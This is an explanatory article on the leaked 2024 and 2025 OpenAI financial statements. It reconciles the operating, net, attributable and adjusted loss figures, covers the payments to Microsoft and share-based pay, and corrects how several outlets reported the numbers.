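# OpenAI's 2025 losses and revenue: the debate over the leaked financial statements

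## The leaked statements and the first reactions

In June 2026 the journalist Ed Zitron published figures from the audited 2024 and 2025 financial statements of OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI had never released the statements. According to them, the company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Commentators have disagreed since then about what the loss means. Some see it as deliberate investment by a company whose sales more than tripled in a year, while others see it as evidence that the business cannot last.

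OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges businesses and software developers to use its models. The company counts more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, but only about 50 million of them subscribe, according to Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year*. ChatGPT did not carry advertisements until February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so the 2025 accounts include no revenue from them. By November 2026, OpenAI's president was saying that business customers brought in most of the revenue. The published figures do not divide revenue by product, so it is unknown whether this was already true in 2025.

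Publicly traded American companies must publish audited accounts. OpenAI is not publicly traded, and before the leak outsiders knew only fragments of its finances, most of which reached the press through investors. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, used disclosures to shareholders to report that OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and burned $2.5 billion in cash, meaning it used up that much more cash than its business brought in. That November, Fortune (2025) described investor documents, obtained by The Wall Street Journal, that forecast full-year sales of $13 billion, spending of roughly $22 billion and a net loss of $9 billion. The sales forecast was almost exactly right, but the audited total for spending was $12 billion higher than forecast. Part of that gap may be because the two totals count different things, since companies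 often leave items such as pay in shares out of the figures they show investors.

OpenAI itself released little information. In an interview on 30 April 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company felt it was "beating our plan at the highest level", but it declined to disclose its revenue, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026).

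### How the figures came out

Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. His short article of 15 June 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), listed the main lines of the income statement for both years, a few items from the balance sheet, and the sums that passed between OpenAI and two of its partners, Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. He wrote that he would keep his commentary to a minimum and promised a closer reading of the documents over the following month.

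He had shared the statements with the Financial Times so that it could check whether they were authentic, according to *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in the newsletter Obsolete. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) and Asianet Newsable both report that people familiar with the matter then confirmed the figures to the newspaper. The confirmation therefore rests on unnamed sources, but the Financial Times found those sources itself.

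The documents are not public. Almost everyone who has written about them works from a list of totals, without the notes in which a company explains what each total includes. Those notes would probably show, for instance, where OpenAI records the cost of computing for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free.

There are nonetheless good reasons to accept the numbers. The cost lines add up to the stated totals, allowing for rounding. The revenue figure also fits earlier reporting. Subtracting the first half's $4.3 billion from the year's $13.07 billion leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half, or nearly $1.5 billion a month. That average is consistent with the Financial Times's report, cited by Ars Technica, that monthly revenue had climbed to almost $2 billion by the end of the year.

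The revenue figure also contradicted earlier claims by Zitron, who published it. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post by a writer who dislikes Zitron's work on AI, recalls that in April 2026 Zitron had called revenue of $13 billion for 2025 "very unlikely". He had used leaked records of OpenAI's use of Microsoft's computers to estimate sales of $2.27 billion in the first half of 2025. If he had altered the accounts to support his case, he is unlikely to have reported revenue of $13.07 billion.

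### The income statement

An income statement starts from sales and takes away costs, one group at a time. These are the lines that Zitron published, in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.907 | 1.57 |
| Total costs and expenses | 12.48 | 34.0 |
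| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Revenue means the sales recorded in the accounts for a period. AI companies more often quote annualized revenue, which scales the latest month or quarter up to a full year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* compared the $13.07 billion in revenue with OpenAI's earlier claim of $20 billion in annualized revenue in 2025 and attributed the difference to "funky business math". Rapid growth during the year is enough to explain the gap, because when sales climb steeply, December's annualized revenue is higher than the total for the year. Monthly sales of about $1.7 billion are enough for an annualized $20 billion.

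Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the service it sells. For OpenAI that is mostly inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, and it grows with use. Revenue minus cost of revenue was $5.57 billion in 2025 (computed from the leaked figures). This difference as a share of revenue is the gross margin, the usual measure of whether a company earns anything on each sale before paying for research, marketing and management.

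The largest cost by far was research and development. It covers work on future products, including training, the computing used to make a new model. Ars Technica points out that this cost exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue in both years. The company would therefore have lost money even with no other expenses. Research made up 56 percent of total costs in 2025, down from 63 percent in 2024 (again computed from the leaked figures).

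By contrast, sales and marketing rose from 9 to 17 percent of total costs. General and administrative expenses, such as those for management, lawyers and accountants, made up about 5 percent of the total in 2025.

Subtracting all of these costs from revenue gives an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. The net loss also includes interest and changes in the value of financial obligations. Accountants then assign part of the net loss to other owners, and the rest is the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which was $38.53 billion in 2025 and $5.09 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure is much larger than the operating loss chiefly because of a non-cash charge, an expense for which no money leaves the company in that period, tied to the rights OpenAI's investors held before it became a for-profit company.

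As for what OpenAI owned at the end of 2025, Zitron reported assets of just over $50 billion, almost half of them in cash.

### The payments to Microsoft

About half of OpenAI's expenses in 2025, $17.2 billion of $34 billion, were to Microsoft, an early investor that rents it computing power. Zitron reported that $10.59 billion of the Microsoft expenses fell under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, $0.53 billion under sales and marketing, and $0.04 billion under administration. He inferred that the research portion was most likely the cost of training models, which is reasonable, though he did not report that the documents described it that way.

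Based on calculations from the leaked figures, Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 and about 55 percent of its research and development budget. The cost of answering ChatGPT users therefore depended largely on OpenAI's terms with Microsoft. The other 45 percent of the research budget, about $8.6 billion, went to staff, other suppliers and other expenses.

An expense recorded in the accounts may also not have been paid yet. At the end of the year, OpenAI still had $3.64 billion in liabilities to Microsoft. Its partners paid it much smaller sums during 2025, with $303 million coming from Microsoft and $867 million from SoftBank. If all of that counts as revenue, which Zitron did not specify, the two companies supplied about 9 percent of OpenAI's sales.

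### The first week's coverage

Two different loss figures circulated that week, $38.5 billion and $21 billion, and readers' first impressions depended a good deal on which one was in the headline. Zitron led with the larger. His "nearly 8X" refers to the increase in the net loss attributable to OpenAI from 2024 to 2025; the operating loss grew far less. He called the company's financial condition "deeply concerning" and its losses "astronomical", and wrote that he did not see how it would become profitable.

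Gizmodo, a technology site, followed him. Its headline about losses growing faster than the company is based on the same two net losses, $5.09 billion and $38.5 billion, and the article omits the operating loss of $20.92 billion. It also calls the increase a "burn rate", which is a mistake because that term refers to cash spent, and the non-cash charge used no cash.

The article is more careful than its headline, however. It includes the Financial Times's much lower loss estimate of about $8 billion, which came from a person familiar with OpenAI's finances and excludes items that should not recur. It concludes that losses are growing however they are measured, and that nobody can yet tell whether revenue is growing fast enough to support the spending. It adds that stock market investors might not mind, since they were bidding up shares of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which was also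 unprofitable.

Other writers started from the operating loss, as in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Jim Edwards, an editor at the business magazine Fortune, gave the most hopeful reading of it. In *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (2026), he noted that losses far exceeded sales but were shrinking relative to them, from $2.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025. He described these amounts as what OpenAI spent to earn a dollar, but they are what it lost per dollar of revenue. Calculated from the leaked figures, spending per dollar of revenue fell from $3.37 to $2.60.

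Edwards said there was "maybe" a path to profit if OpenAI trimmed research and marketing and also raised prices or found new sources of revenue. He thought research would be the hardest to cut because AI companies keep their customers only as long as they have the best models. He named research and marketing as the two biggest expenses, overlooking the $7.5 billion cost of revenue. That omission matters for his argument because a company can cut advertising more easily than it can cut the cost of serving existing customers.

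Ars Technica also reported that the operating loss had fallen from 237 to 160 percent of revenue, but its reporter, Kyle Orland, was less positive about it. He described the ratio as only slightly improved and called the rise in the dollar loss a concerning direction for a company that was telling investors it hoped to be profitable by 2030. The ratio fell by about a third, which is more than slight, but Orland had reasons to doubt that it would keep falling. Business customers were starting to resist pricing by the amount of text a model processes and to demand a measurable return on their spending. Competition from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, might force OpenAI to lower its subscription prices. OpenAI had also begun to cut back. In March it shut down Sora, its video generator, and around the same time its head of applications, Fidji Simo, told employees there would be fewer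 "side quests".

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported on the technology site The Next Web that OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion had beaten its internal target of $10 billion. That target is probably an early one, because the documents OpenAI showed investors in the summer of 2025 already forecast $13 billion, which the company met but did not exceed. Stan judged that losses on this scale would kill almost any business with less capital. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion.

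Allie Garfinkle, who edits Fortune's newsletter on private investment, wrote in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) that the numbers "look bad" by the normal standards for giant companies. She thought they looked worse beside Anthropic's annualized revenue of around $47 billion, although Anthropic's own losses were unknown. But she did not think they revealed anything that people did not already know to be "directionally true". In her view, OpenAI was spending wildly to win a contest it had started, and it was unclear whether that would work.

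She was right about the direction. The forecasts that Fortune had described seven months earlier included an operating loss of roughly $74 billion for 2028, so nobody who followed the company could have expected a profit in 2025. The leak added detail, above all a breakdown of costs that outsiders could compare with revenue line by line.

Garfinkle was also cautious because she had not seen the documents herself. Some readers would not have learned where the figures originated. The Reuters report by Tanna (2026), *OpenAI spending hit $34 billion last year ahead of planned IPO*, credited only the Financial Times, and Pixel Envy criticized Reuters and several other outlets for leaving out Zitron.

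OpenAI declined to comment on the leaked figures, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). About a week before the leak, the company had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. An IPO would require OpenAI to publish its own accounts.

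## Four figures for the 2025 loss

There are four figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss: an operating loss of $20.92 billion, a net loss attributable to OpenAI of $38.53 billion, a total net loss of $60.35 billion, and an adjusted loss of about $8 billion from the Financial Times's source. All four can be correct because they measure different things.

All but the adjusted loss come from the audited statements, and they connect as follows (in billions of dollars):

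| Item | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Plus the loss from revaluing convertible interests and warrants | 41.55 |
| Less other net income | 2.12 |
| Total net loss | 60.35 |
| Less the part assigned to "noncontrolling members capital" | 17.87 |
| Less the part assigned to "redeemable noncontrolling interests" | 3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 |

Zitron published every amount except the $2.12 billion of other net income, which is the remainder after accounting for the other leaked figures. He attributed it to minor factors such as interest. Interest alone probably does not explain it, because even $40 billion held all year at 5 percent would have earned only $2 billion, and OpenAI had less than $20 billion in mid-2025. The rest may be unreported gains on other items.

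### Why investors' money counted as a debt

The $41.55 billion charge is larger than everything OpenAI spent on its operations in 2025, but OpenAI did not pay it to anyone. The Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* explains why. Before the company restructured in October 2025, its investors held convertible interests (rights that can later turn into shares) rather than ordinary shares. American accounting rules classed these rights as liabilities, meaning amounts the company owes, and OpenAI had to revalue them periodically as its valuation rose.

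Suppose, for example, that an investor puts $10 million into a small company that is worth $100 million, counting the new money. In return, the investor gets a right to a tenth of the company, to be exchanged for shares later. The company has $10 million more in cash, but it also owes the investor something worth $10 million, which its accountants record as a debt. A year later, new investors value the company at $300 million. The right is now worth $30 million, so the accountants raise the debt to match. The $20 million increase goes into the income statement as a loss, even if the company broke even on its sales and paid the investor nothing. When the investor exchanges the right for shares, the debt disappears, and later changes in the company's value don't affect its profit or loss.

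The more such a company's valuation rises, the larger the loss it reports. If OpenAI's valuation had fallen in 2025, the company would have recorded a gain under the same rule.

Zitron wrote that OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company led to the $41.55 billion loss. Gizmodo wrote that investors received the convertible interests at the conversion, but investors already held those interests before then. OpenAI's rising valuation caused the loss, and the restructuring ended the convertible-interest arrangement behind it.

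The timing supports this. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note that revaluing the convertible interests reportedly accounted for half of OpenAI's net loss in the first half of 2025, months before the restructuring. They left the charge out of their own estimates because it affects only how investors would divide any profits, not whether the products make money.

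The half-year figures follow the same pattern as the annual ones. OpenAI's operating loss in the first half of 2025 was $7.8 billion, according to DigiTimes' *OpenAI posts US$7.8b operating loss despite US$4.3b revenue in 1H25*, and its net loss was $13.5 billion. If revaluation made up half of the net loss, it came to about $6.8 billion, which leaves roughly $35 billion of the annual charge for the second half of the year, when OpenAI's valuation was climbing. By August the company was in early talks about a share sale that would value it at about $500 billion.

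Before the leak, people who had only the net losses could easily mistake them for spending. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the $13.5 billion loss, along with an estimated $11.5 billion loss for the third quarter, while asking whether taxpayers might have to cover the company's bills. About half of the $13.5 billion came from a revaluation, which OpenAI didn't have to pay, so that half had little bearing on her question.

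Zitron had run into the same difficulty in an earlier issue of his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, titled *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*. He assumed a third-quarter net loss of $12 billion, added about $3.3 billion of revenue, concluded that three months of operations must have cost over $15 billion, and asked where the money was going. The accounts he later obtained make that cost unlikely. Costs in the first half were about $12.1 billion (the operating loss plus revenue), so a $15.3 billion third quarter would leave under $7 billion of the year's $34 billion for the fourth, even though the company was growing fast. Much of the money he couldn't account for was probably revaluation.

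### The two sizes of the charge

The Financial Times's source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, $11.5 billion less than the amount in the statements. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿*, a Chinese-language article by 赵 for the financial site Wallstreetcn, gives both figures. Neither it nor the Financial Times article explains the difference.

The two figures may cover different things. The source was describing the convertible interests, whereas the line in the statements also includes warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Or the source may have meant only the part of the charge left after accountants assigned some of the loss to other owners. The source told the newspaper that the charge explained the large majority of the rise in the loss attributable to OpenAI. That loss rose by $33.4 billion, so a charge of $30 billion fits the description, while one of $41.55 billion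 would exceed the whole increase.

Which is right makes little difference for judging OpenAI's business in 2025, since neither amount involved cash, but it could matter for later years. The source does not expect the charge to recur, because the convertible interests are gone, but warrants can outlast a restructuring. Rolfes (2026) notes in *An Eye on OpenAI*, a report for the data company PitchBook, that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a warrant for an undisclosed number of shares. If OpenAI's accountants treat that warrant as a liability, a rising share price would again add to the net loss.

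### Losses assigned to other owners

The step from $60.35 billion to $38.53 billion is less dramatic, but harder to explain from the information that is public. A company that controls another without owning all of it includes all of the other company's sales and costs in its own accounts. A line near the bottom then assigns the outside owners their share of the profit or loss. If a parent owns 60 percent of a subsidiary that loses $100 million, the group's net loss includes the full $100 million, but in the simplest case only $60 million is attributable to the parent.

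OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of its 2025 net loss to others in this way. Zitron described the step as removing costs and said it was unclear how OpenAI had reconciled it. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, agreed that the step's meaning is not documented, though its effect on the total is. Judging by their labels, the two lines probably refer to outside stakes in companies within the OpenAI group, since owners of a limited liability company are usually called members and a redeemable interest is generally one that its holder can require the company to buy back. The published figures do not identify the holders.

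The group still bore the costs, so "removing" is the wrong word. Assigning part of the loss to other owners affects only whose loss it counts as. OpenAI assigned them 42 percent of its total net loss in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025 (computed from the leaked figures), so the attributable loss can rise or fall because of the ownership structure alone.

On paper, OpenAI's own shareholders lost $38.53 billion in 2025, and all the owners together lost $60.35 billion. Neither figure is a good measure of how much worse off anyone was, because most of the loss comes from an increase in the value of investors' rights in OpenAI. The investors who held those rights were richer at the end of the year than at the beginning.

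### The adjusted loss of $8 billion

The Financial Times's source calculated a loss of about $8 billion by excluding the valuation charge and "other non-cash expenses". The newspaper's examples of these expenses were employees' pay in shares and computing credits from Microsoft.

Gizmodo described the result as the loss without "all of the stuff that should be one-time costs". That is true of the valuation charge but not of the other two items. The mistake is easy to make because subtracting the source's $30 billion from $38.53 billion also leaves about $8.5 billion. But that remainder would still include pay in shares and leave out the losses assigned to other owners. 赵 mistakenly calls the $8 billion OpenAI's actual operating loss, although the same article later gives the audited operating loss as $20.9 billion.

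Without the valuation charge, the total net loss would have been $18.8 billion. Subtracting share-based pay, which press reports put at about $6 billion, leaves $12.8 billion. To reach $8 billion, the source would have had to remove another $4.8 billion, or $6.9 billion if it started from the operating loss. Microsoft credits presumably make up much of that remainder, along with other non-cash expenses such as equipment depreciation. These amounts are calculated from rounded figures, and OpenAI has not confirmed any of the steps.

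Microsoft invested in OpenAI partly by supplying computing credits, and received a large ownership stake in return. When OpenAI uses a credit to train a model, it records an expense but sends Microsoft no money. If the whole $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion consisted of credits, they covered between 28 and 40 percent of OpenAI's $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft that year. Once the credits run out, OpenAI will have to pay cash for the same amount of computing or do without it. An adjusted loss that excludes the credits is therefore a poor measure of what the business costs to run, though it may accurately reflect the cash spent in 2025.

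### Whether pay in shares is a real cost

Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI paid its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025. That comes to about $6 billion, or 46 percent of revenue. The published lines of the income statement do not list pay in shares separately, so the audited amount may differ somewhat.

OpenAI's pay in shares is high even for a technology company. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* quotes the Journal's comparison with other companies in the year before they went public, when pay in shares was 33 percent of revenue at Palantir, 15 percent at Google and 6 percent at Facebook.

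The case for leaving stock compensation out of the loss is that OpenAI can issue shares without spending money. When employees sell their shares, the cash need not come from the company. A Reuters report carried by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, described a sale in October 2025 in which outside investors bought OpenAI stock, and the company had authorized more than $10 billion of such sales. Someone who wants to know how soon OpenAI will need to raise money again has good reason to ignore an expense that doesn't use the company's cash. Pay at this level may also be temporary. Sevilla and colleagues call it debatable whether such high packages for technical staff will continue as the industry matures.

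On the other hand, employees accept the shares in place of money. If OpenAI stopped handing them out, it would have to pay higher salaries or lose people to competitors, and Meta had already hired more than 20 of its staff. Every new share also leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The Israeli technology site CTech lists substantial dilution of this kind among the effects of OpenAI's pay, along with a growing operating loss. The cash argument is also not quite complete, because investors who buy shares from employees might otherwise have bought new ones from OpenAI.

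Sevilla and colleagues count pay in shares as a staff cost. They estimate that during the four months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the staff involved in running OpenAI's products cost about $0.2 billion in salaries and benefits and about $1 billion in shares. Leaving out the shares would reduce the estimated cost of these employees to about a sixth of the total.

The argument for counting pay in shares is stronger. The cash argument shows only that someone other than OpenAI pays initially, and the expense has not shrunk so far. Documents that investors saw in the summer of 2025 projected that it would increase by about $3 billion a year through 2030. The operating loss of $20.92 billion is therefore the best of the four figures for what a year of OpenAI's operations cost, including its research on future models. It includes pay in shares and the computing that credits paid for, and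 it excludes the valuation charge, which was unrelated to operations. Adjusted figures are still used. Rolfes, for example, calculated an adjusted operating loss of about $6.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

### Cash burn and the forecast to investors

The best evidence of how much cash OpenAI burned in 2025 is the figure it reported to investors, which none of the three audited losses measures. It was about $8 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on projections that OpenAI revised in early 2026. A figure of $8.5 billion also circulates, but the Cyprus Mail (2025), carrying a Reuters report from September 2025, gave it as a target.

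OpenAI's cash burn and adjusted loss were almost the same, although the two measures can differ. A company can spend cash on equipment whose cost its accounts spread over several years, and it can delay spending cash by paying its suppliers late. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, some of which will have been for computing it had already used. Still, the match suggests that the Financial Times's source was describing something very close to the cash burn, perhaps under another name.

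OpenAI had a similar gap between its operating loss and cash burn in the first half of the year, when it lost $7.8 billion on operations but burned only $2.5 billion. The Information reported at the time that some of the company's largest expenses, including stock payments to employees, were non-cash. Those stock payments accounted for $2.5 billion of the $5.3 billion gap, leaving $2.8 billion for credits, other non-cash expenses and bills not yet paid. Cash burn more than doubled to about $5.5 billion in the second half.

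These distinctions also matter when comparing the 2025 loss with the forecast OpenAI gave investors that summer. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reported a projected loss of $9 billion. That forecast looks far too low beside the audited operating loss, and the $12 billion of spending above the forecast accounts for the whole difference.

Most of that $12 billion probably comes from different definitions of the loss. Pay in shares, Microsoft credits and similar items add up to between $10.8 billion and $12.9 billion, by the calculation above. A forecast that left them out would fall short of the audited total by roughly that much, even if OpenAI had spent exactly what it planned. The $9 billion forecast, which Smith calls a net loss, looks much more like a cash figure. It equals the cash burn that OpenAI was projecting for 2025 at about the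 same time, according to The Decoder. If so, OpenAI burned slightly less cash than it had told investors to expect, $8 billion instead of $9 billion.

The forecast may have included pay in shares, and OpenAI may have overspent by billions. The Decoder reports that the company had to buy expensive extra computing capacity at short notice in 2025 because demand exceeded its expectations, so some costs certainly ran over. But a $12 billion cash overrun would have shown up in the cash burn, and it did not.

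Confusing the operating loss with cash burn can lead to bad estimates of how long OpenAI's money would last. Garfinkle listed the operating loss and then called the company a "legendary cash furnace", though well over half of that loss consumed no cash during the year. Cape Fear Advisors divided the roughly $25 billion in cash on the year-end balance sheet by the operating loss and concluded that OpenAI had enough for about a year. That cash would have lasted about three years at the 2025 rate of cash burn. OpenAI may have had more, since The Decoder puts the year-end balance at roughly $40 billion, which perhaps includes securities it could sell quickly. A year was still a fair estimate for the $25 billion, because OpenAI expected to burn about that much in 2026.

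## Whether losses grew faster than revenue

Gizmodo's headline, that OpenAI's losses are growing faster than the company, is true of some losses and false of others. It also depends on whether growth means percent or dollars. The changes from 2024 to 2025, computed from the leaked figures, were (amounts in billions of dollars):

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
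| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 9.37 | 253 |
| Total costs and expenses | 12.48 | 34.0 | 21.52 | 172 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 12.14 | 138 |
| Total net loss | 8.84 | 60.35 | 51.51 | 583 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 | 33.44 | 657 |

In percentage terms, revenue grew almost twice as fast as the operating loss. The net loss attributable to OpenAI grew much faster than revenue, mainly because of the revaluation of investors' rights. Without that charge, the total net loss would have grown by 113 percent. But in dollars, all three losses grew by more than revenue did.

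"Growing faster" usually refers to a rate, and the operating loss is the best measure of what the year's operations cost. The headline claim that losses grew faster than revenue is wrong when it is read as comparing the growth rates of operating loss and revenue. The comparison in dollars still matters because investors have to fund the losses, and OpenAI's operating loss was $12.14 billion larger in 2025 than in 2024.

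Revenue growth also varies with the measure, though less. Fortune (2026) reported Friar's statement that annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, an increase of about 233 percent. The Financial Times put revenue at $2 billion a month at the end of 2025 and $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024, which would be a sixfold rise. That rise is probably too high, because OpenAI's revenue averaged $0.93 billion a quarter over 2024 and was growing so quickly that it should have been well above $1 billion by the last quarter. Friar's $6 billion implies $1.5 billion a quarter. All of these growth rates exceed the operating loss's 138 percent.

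### What the June articles compared

Like Zitron and Gizmodo, the Financial Times measured the growth in losses by the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which was 7.6 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. Other articles compared revenue with costs. TechSpot wrote that the cost of building and running the technology was "rising even faster" than the technology was scaling, and the financial newswire RTTNews wrote that expenses "shot up even more" than revenue. Both statements are true in dollars but false in percent. Costs rose by $21.52 billion and revenue by $9.37 billion, but revenue grew by a larger percentage. TechSpot's article ends with the question of how long growth can continue to outpace the cost of infrastructure, which contradicts its opening. The writer seems to have switched from dollars to percent without noticing.

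Edwards and Ars Technica gave the operating loss both in dollars and relative to revenue. Garfinkle listed the dollar amounts for both years but calculated no rates. Stan compared spending with revenue only for 2025, which can't show whether the gap is widening. He correctly put spending at more than two and a half times revenue, although the line under his headline rounds this up to "nearly three dollars for every one".

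Pixel Envy wrote that the adjusted loss of $8 billion was roughly 60 percent more than in 2024. Its 2024 figure must be the $5.09 billion net loss attributable to OpenAI. That figure includes share-based pay and computing credits, and it leaves out $3.74 billion assigned to other owners. Compared with the total net loss of $8.84 billion, $8 billion would be a decrease of about 10 percent. Neither percentage shows how the adjusted loss changed, because an adjusted loss for 2024 has not come out. The post also says that the operating loss "is shrinking", which is true only relative to revenue.

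### Losses and spending per dollar of revenue

OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60. Edwards mistook these figures for spending per dollar of revenue, which fell from $3.37 to $2.60. The spending figure is always exactly $1 higher because the operating loss is spending minus revenue.

OpenAI lost $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025, so it needed to save $1.60 on each dollar of sales to break even. A reader who mistakes the $1.60 for spending will think it needed to save only 60 cents, because a company breaks even when it spends $1 per dollar of revenue.

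The mistake also distorts comparisons with other reports. In November 2025, Smith wrote that OpenAI was spending about $1.69 for every dollar of revenue, based on the forecast for that year. The comparable figure is $2.60, which is far worse, although the forecast probably left out non-cash expenses. Using Edwards's $1.60 instead makes OpenAI appear to have done slightly better than it forecast.

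Both ratios average over all of OpenAI's sales. The change between the two years looks worse. Revenue more than tripled, growing by $9.37 billion, but costs grew by $21.52 billion, or about $2.30 for each added dollar of revenue. The new sales did not cause all of the added cost, since much of it was research on future models.

### Which costs grew

Comparing costs one line at a time shows where the improvement in the ratio came from (again computed from the leaked figures, so the columns may not add up exactly):

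| | Growth in percent | Per dollar of revenue, 2024 | Per dollar of revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 183 | $0.72 | $0.57 |
| Research and development | 146 | $2.11 | $1.47 |
| Sales and marketing | 416 | $0.30 | $0.44 |
| General and administrative | 73 | $0.25 | $0.12 |
| Total | 172 | $3.37 | $2.60 |

Only sales and marketing spending grew faster than revenue. If it had grown at the same rate, OpenAI would have spent about $3.9 billion on it instead of $5.73 billion, and the operating loss would have been about $1.8 billion smaller. Sales and marketing spending rose by $4.62 billion, which more than offset the $4.52 billion increase in revenue minus cost of revenue. It is unclear what the category includes, so some of this spending may not have gone to advertising and salespeople.

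OpenAI's spending per dollar of revenue fell by 77 cents, mostly because revenue grew faster than research spending, which accounts for 64 cents of the drop. The cost of delivering the service fell by 14 cents per dollar of revenue, but an increase in marketing spending per dollar of revenue almost exactly offset that.

In Obsolete, Lovely compares revenue with cost of revenue alone and argues that a company that makes money on each customer can eventually outgrow even very high fixed costs, which for OpenAI are mostly the costs of training future models. His reasoning holds if those costs are fixed, but OpenAI's research and development costs rose by $11.37 billion in 2025, $2 billion more than its revenue did. OpenAI can outgrow its research budget only if that budget grows much more slowly than it did in 2025.

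### Why the ratio can improve while the loss grows

The ratio improves whenever revenue grows by a larger percentage than costs. But when a company's costs far exceed its revenue, revenue must grow much faster than costs in percentage terms to keep the dollar loss from growing. OpenAI spent $3.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024, so each 1 percent increase in costs added as many dollars as a 3.37 percent increase in revenue. Revenue grew 253 percent in 2025, so costs could have grown by at most 75 percent without increasing the loss, but they grew by 172 percent.

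OpenAI's own plans follow the same pattern. In the documents that Smith described, OpenAI projected a $74 billion operating loss for 2028, about three-quarters of that year's expected revenue. That loss would be more than three times as large as in 2025 but less than half as large relative to revenue. The pattern also appeared in 2026. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

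OpenAI's spending per dollar of revenue could fall every year without the company ever making a profit. If every new dollar of revenue kept bringing $2.30 of new costs, as in 2025, spending per dollar of revenue would keep falling from $2.60 toward $2.30, but never below it. At $100 billion of revenue, OpenAI would spend $2.34 per dollar and lose about $134 billion a year. To break even, it has to reach a point where an added dollar of revenue brings less than a dollar of added cost.

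### When the trend would reach break-even

A simple way to see what the 2025 growth rates imply is to suppose that they continue, with revenue multiplying by 3.53 every year and costs by 2.72. Spending was 2.60 times revenue in 2025, and revenue would gain on it by a factor of 3.53 ÷ 2.72, or about 1.30, each year. The number of years until they meet is then the logarithm of 2.60 divided by the logarithm of 1.30, which is about 3.7. The results for each year, in billions of dollars, are:

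| | Revenue | Costs | Loss or profit | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 46 | 93 | loss of 46 | $1.01 |
| 2027 | 163 | 252 | loss of 89 | $0.55 |
| 2028 | 576 | 687 | loss of 111 | $0.19 |
| 2029 | 2,035 | 1,873 | profit of 162 | none |

On this path OpenAI would lose about $247 billion in three years and break even at annual revenue of roughly $1.4 trillion. The largest loss would come in 2028, the year before the first profit. So a company's dollar loss can grow even as it approaches break-even. But the path assumes that the added cost per added dollar of revenue falls from $2.30 in 2025 to $1.77 in 2026 and $1.37 in 2027, and drops below a dollar only in 2029. The accounts for 2024 and 2025 don't show that it will.

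Revenue of $1.4 trillion is also far beyond anything OpenAI expects. In February 2026 the company forecast more than $280 billion for 2030, and by September it had raised that to $350 billion, as reported by 鲍 in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. Even much slower growth would be rare. Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade, according to The Decoder, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Under the extrapolation, OpenAI would pass $100 billion in 2027.

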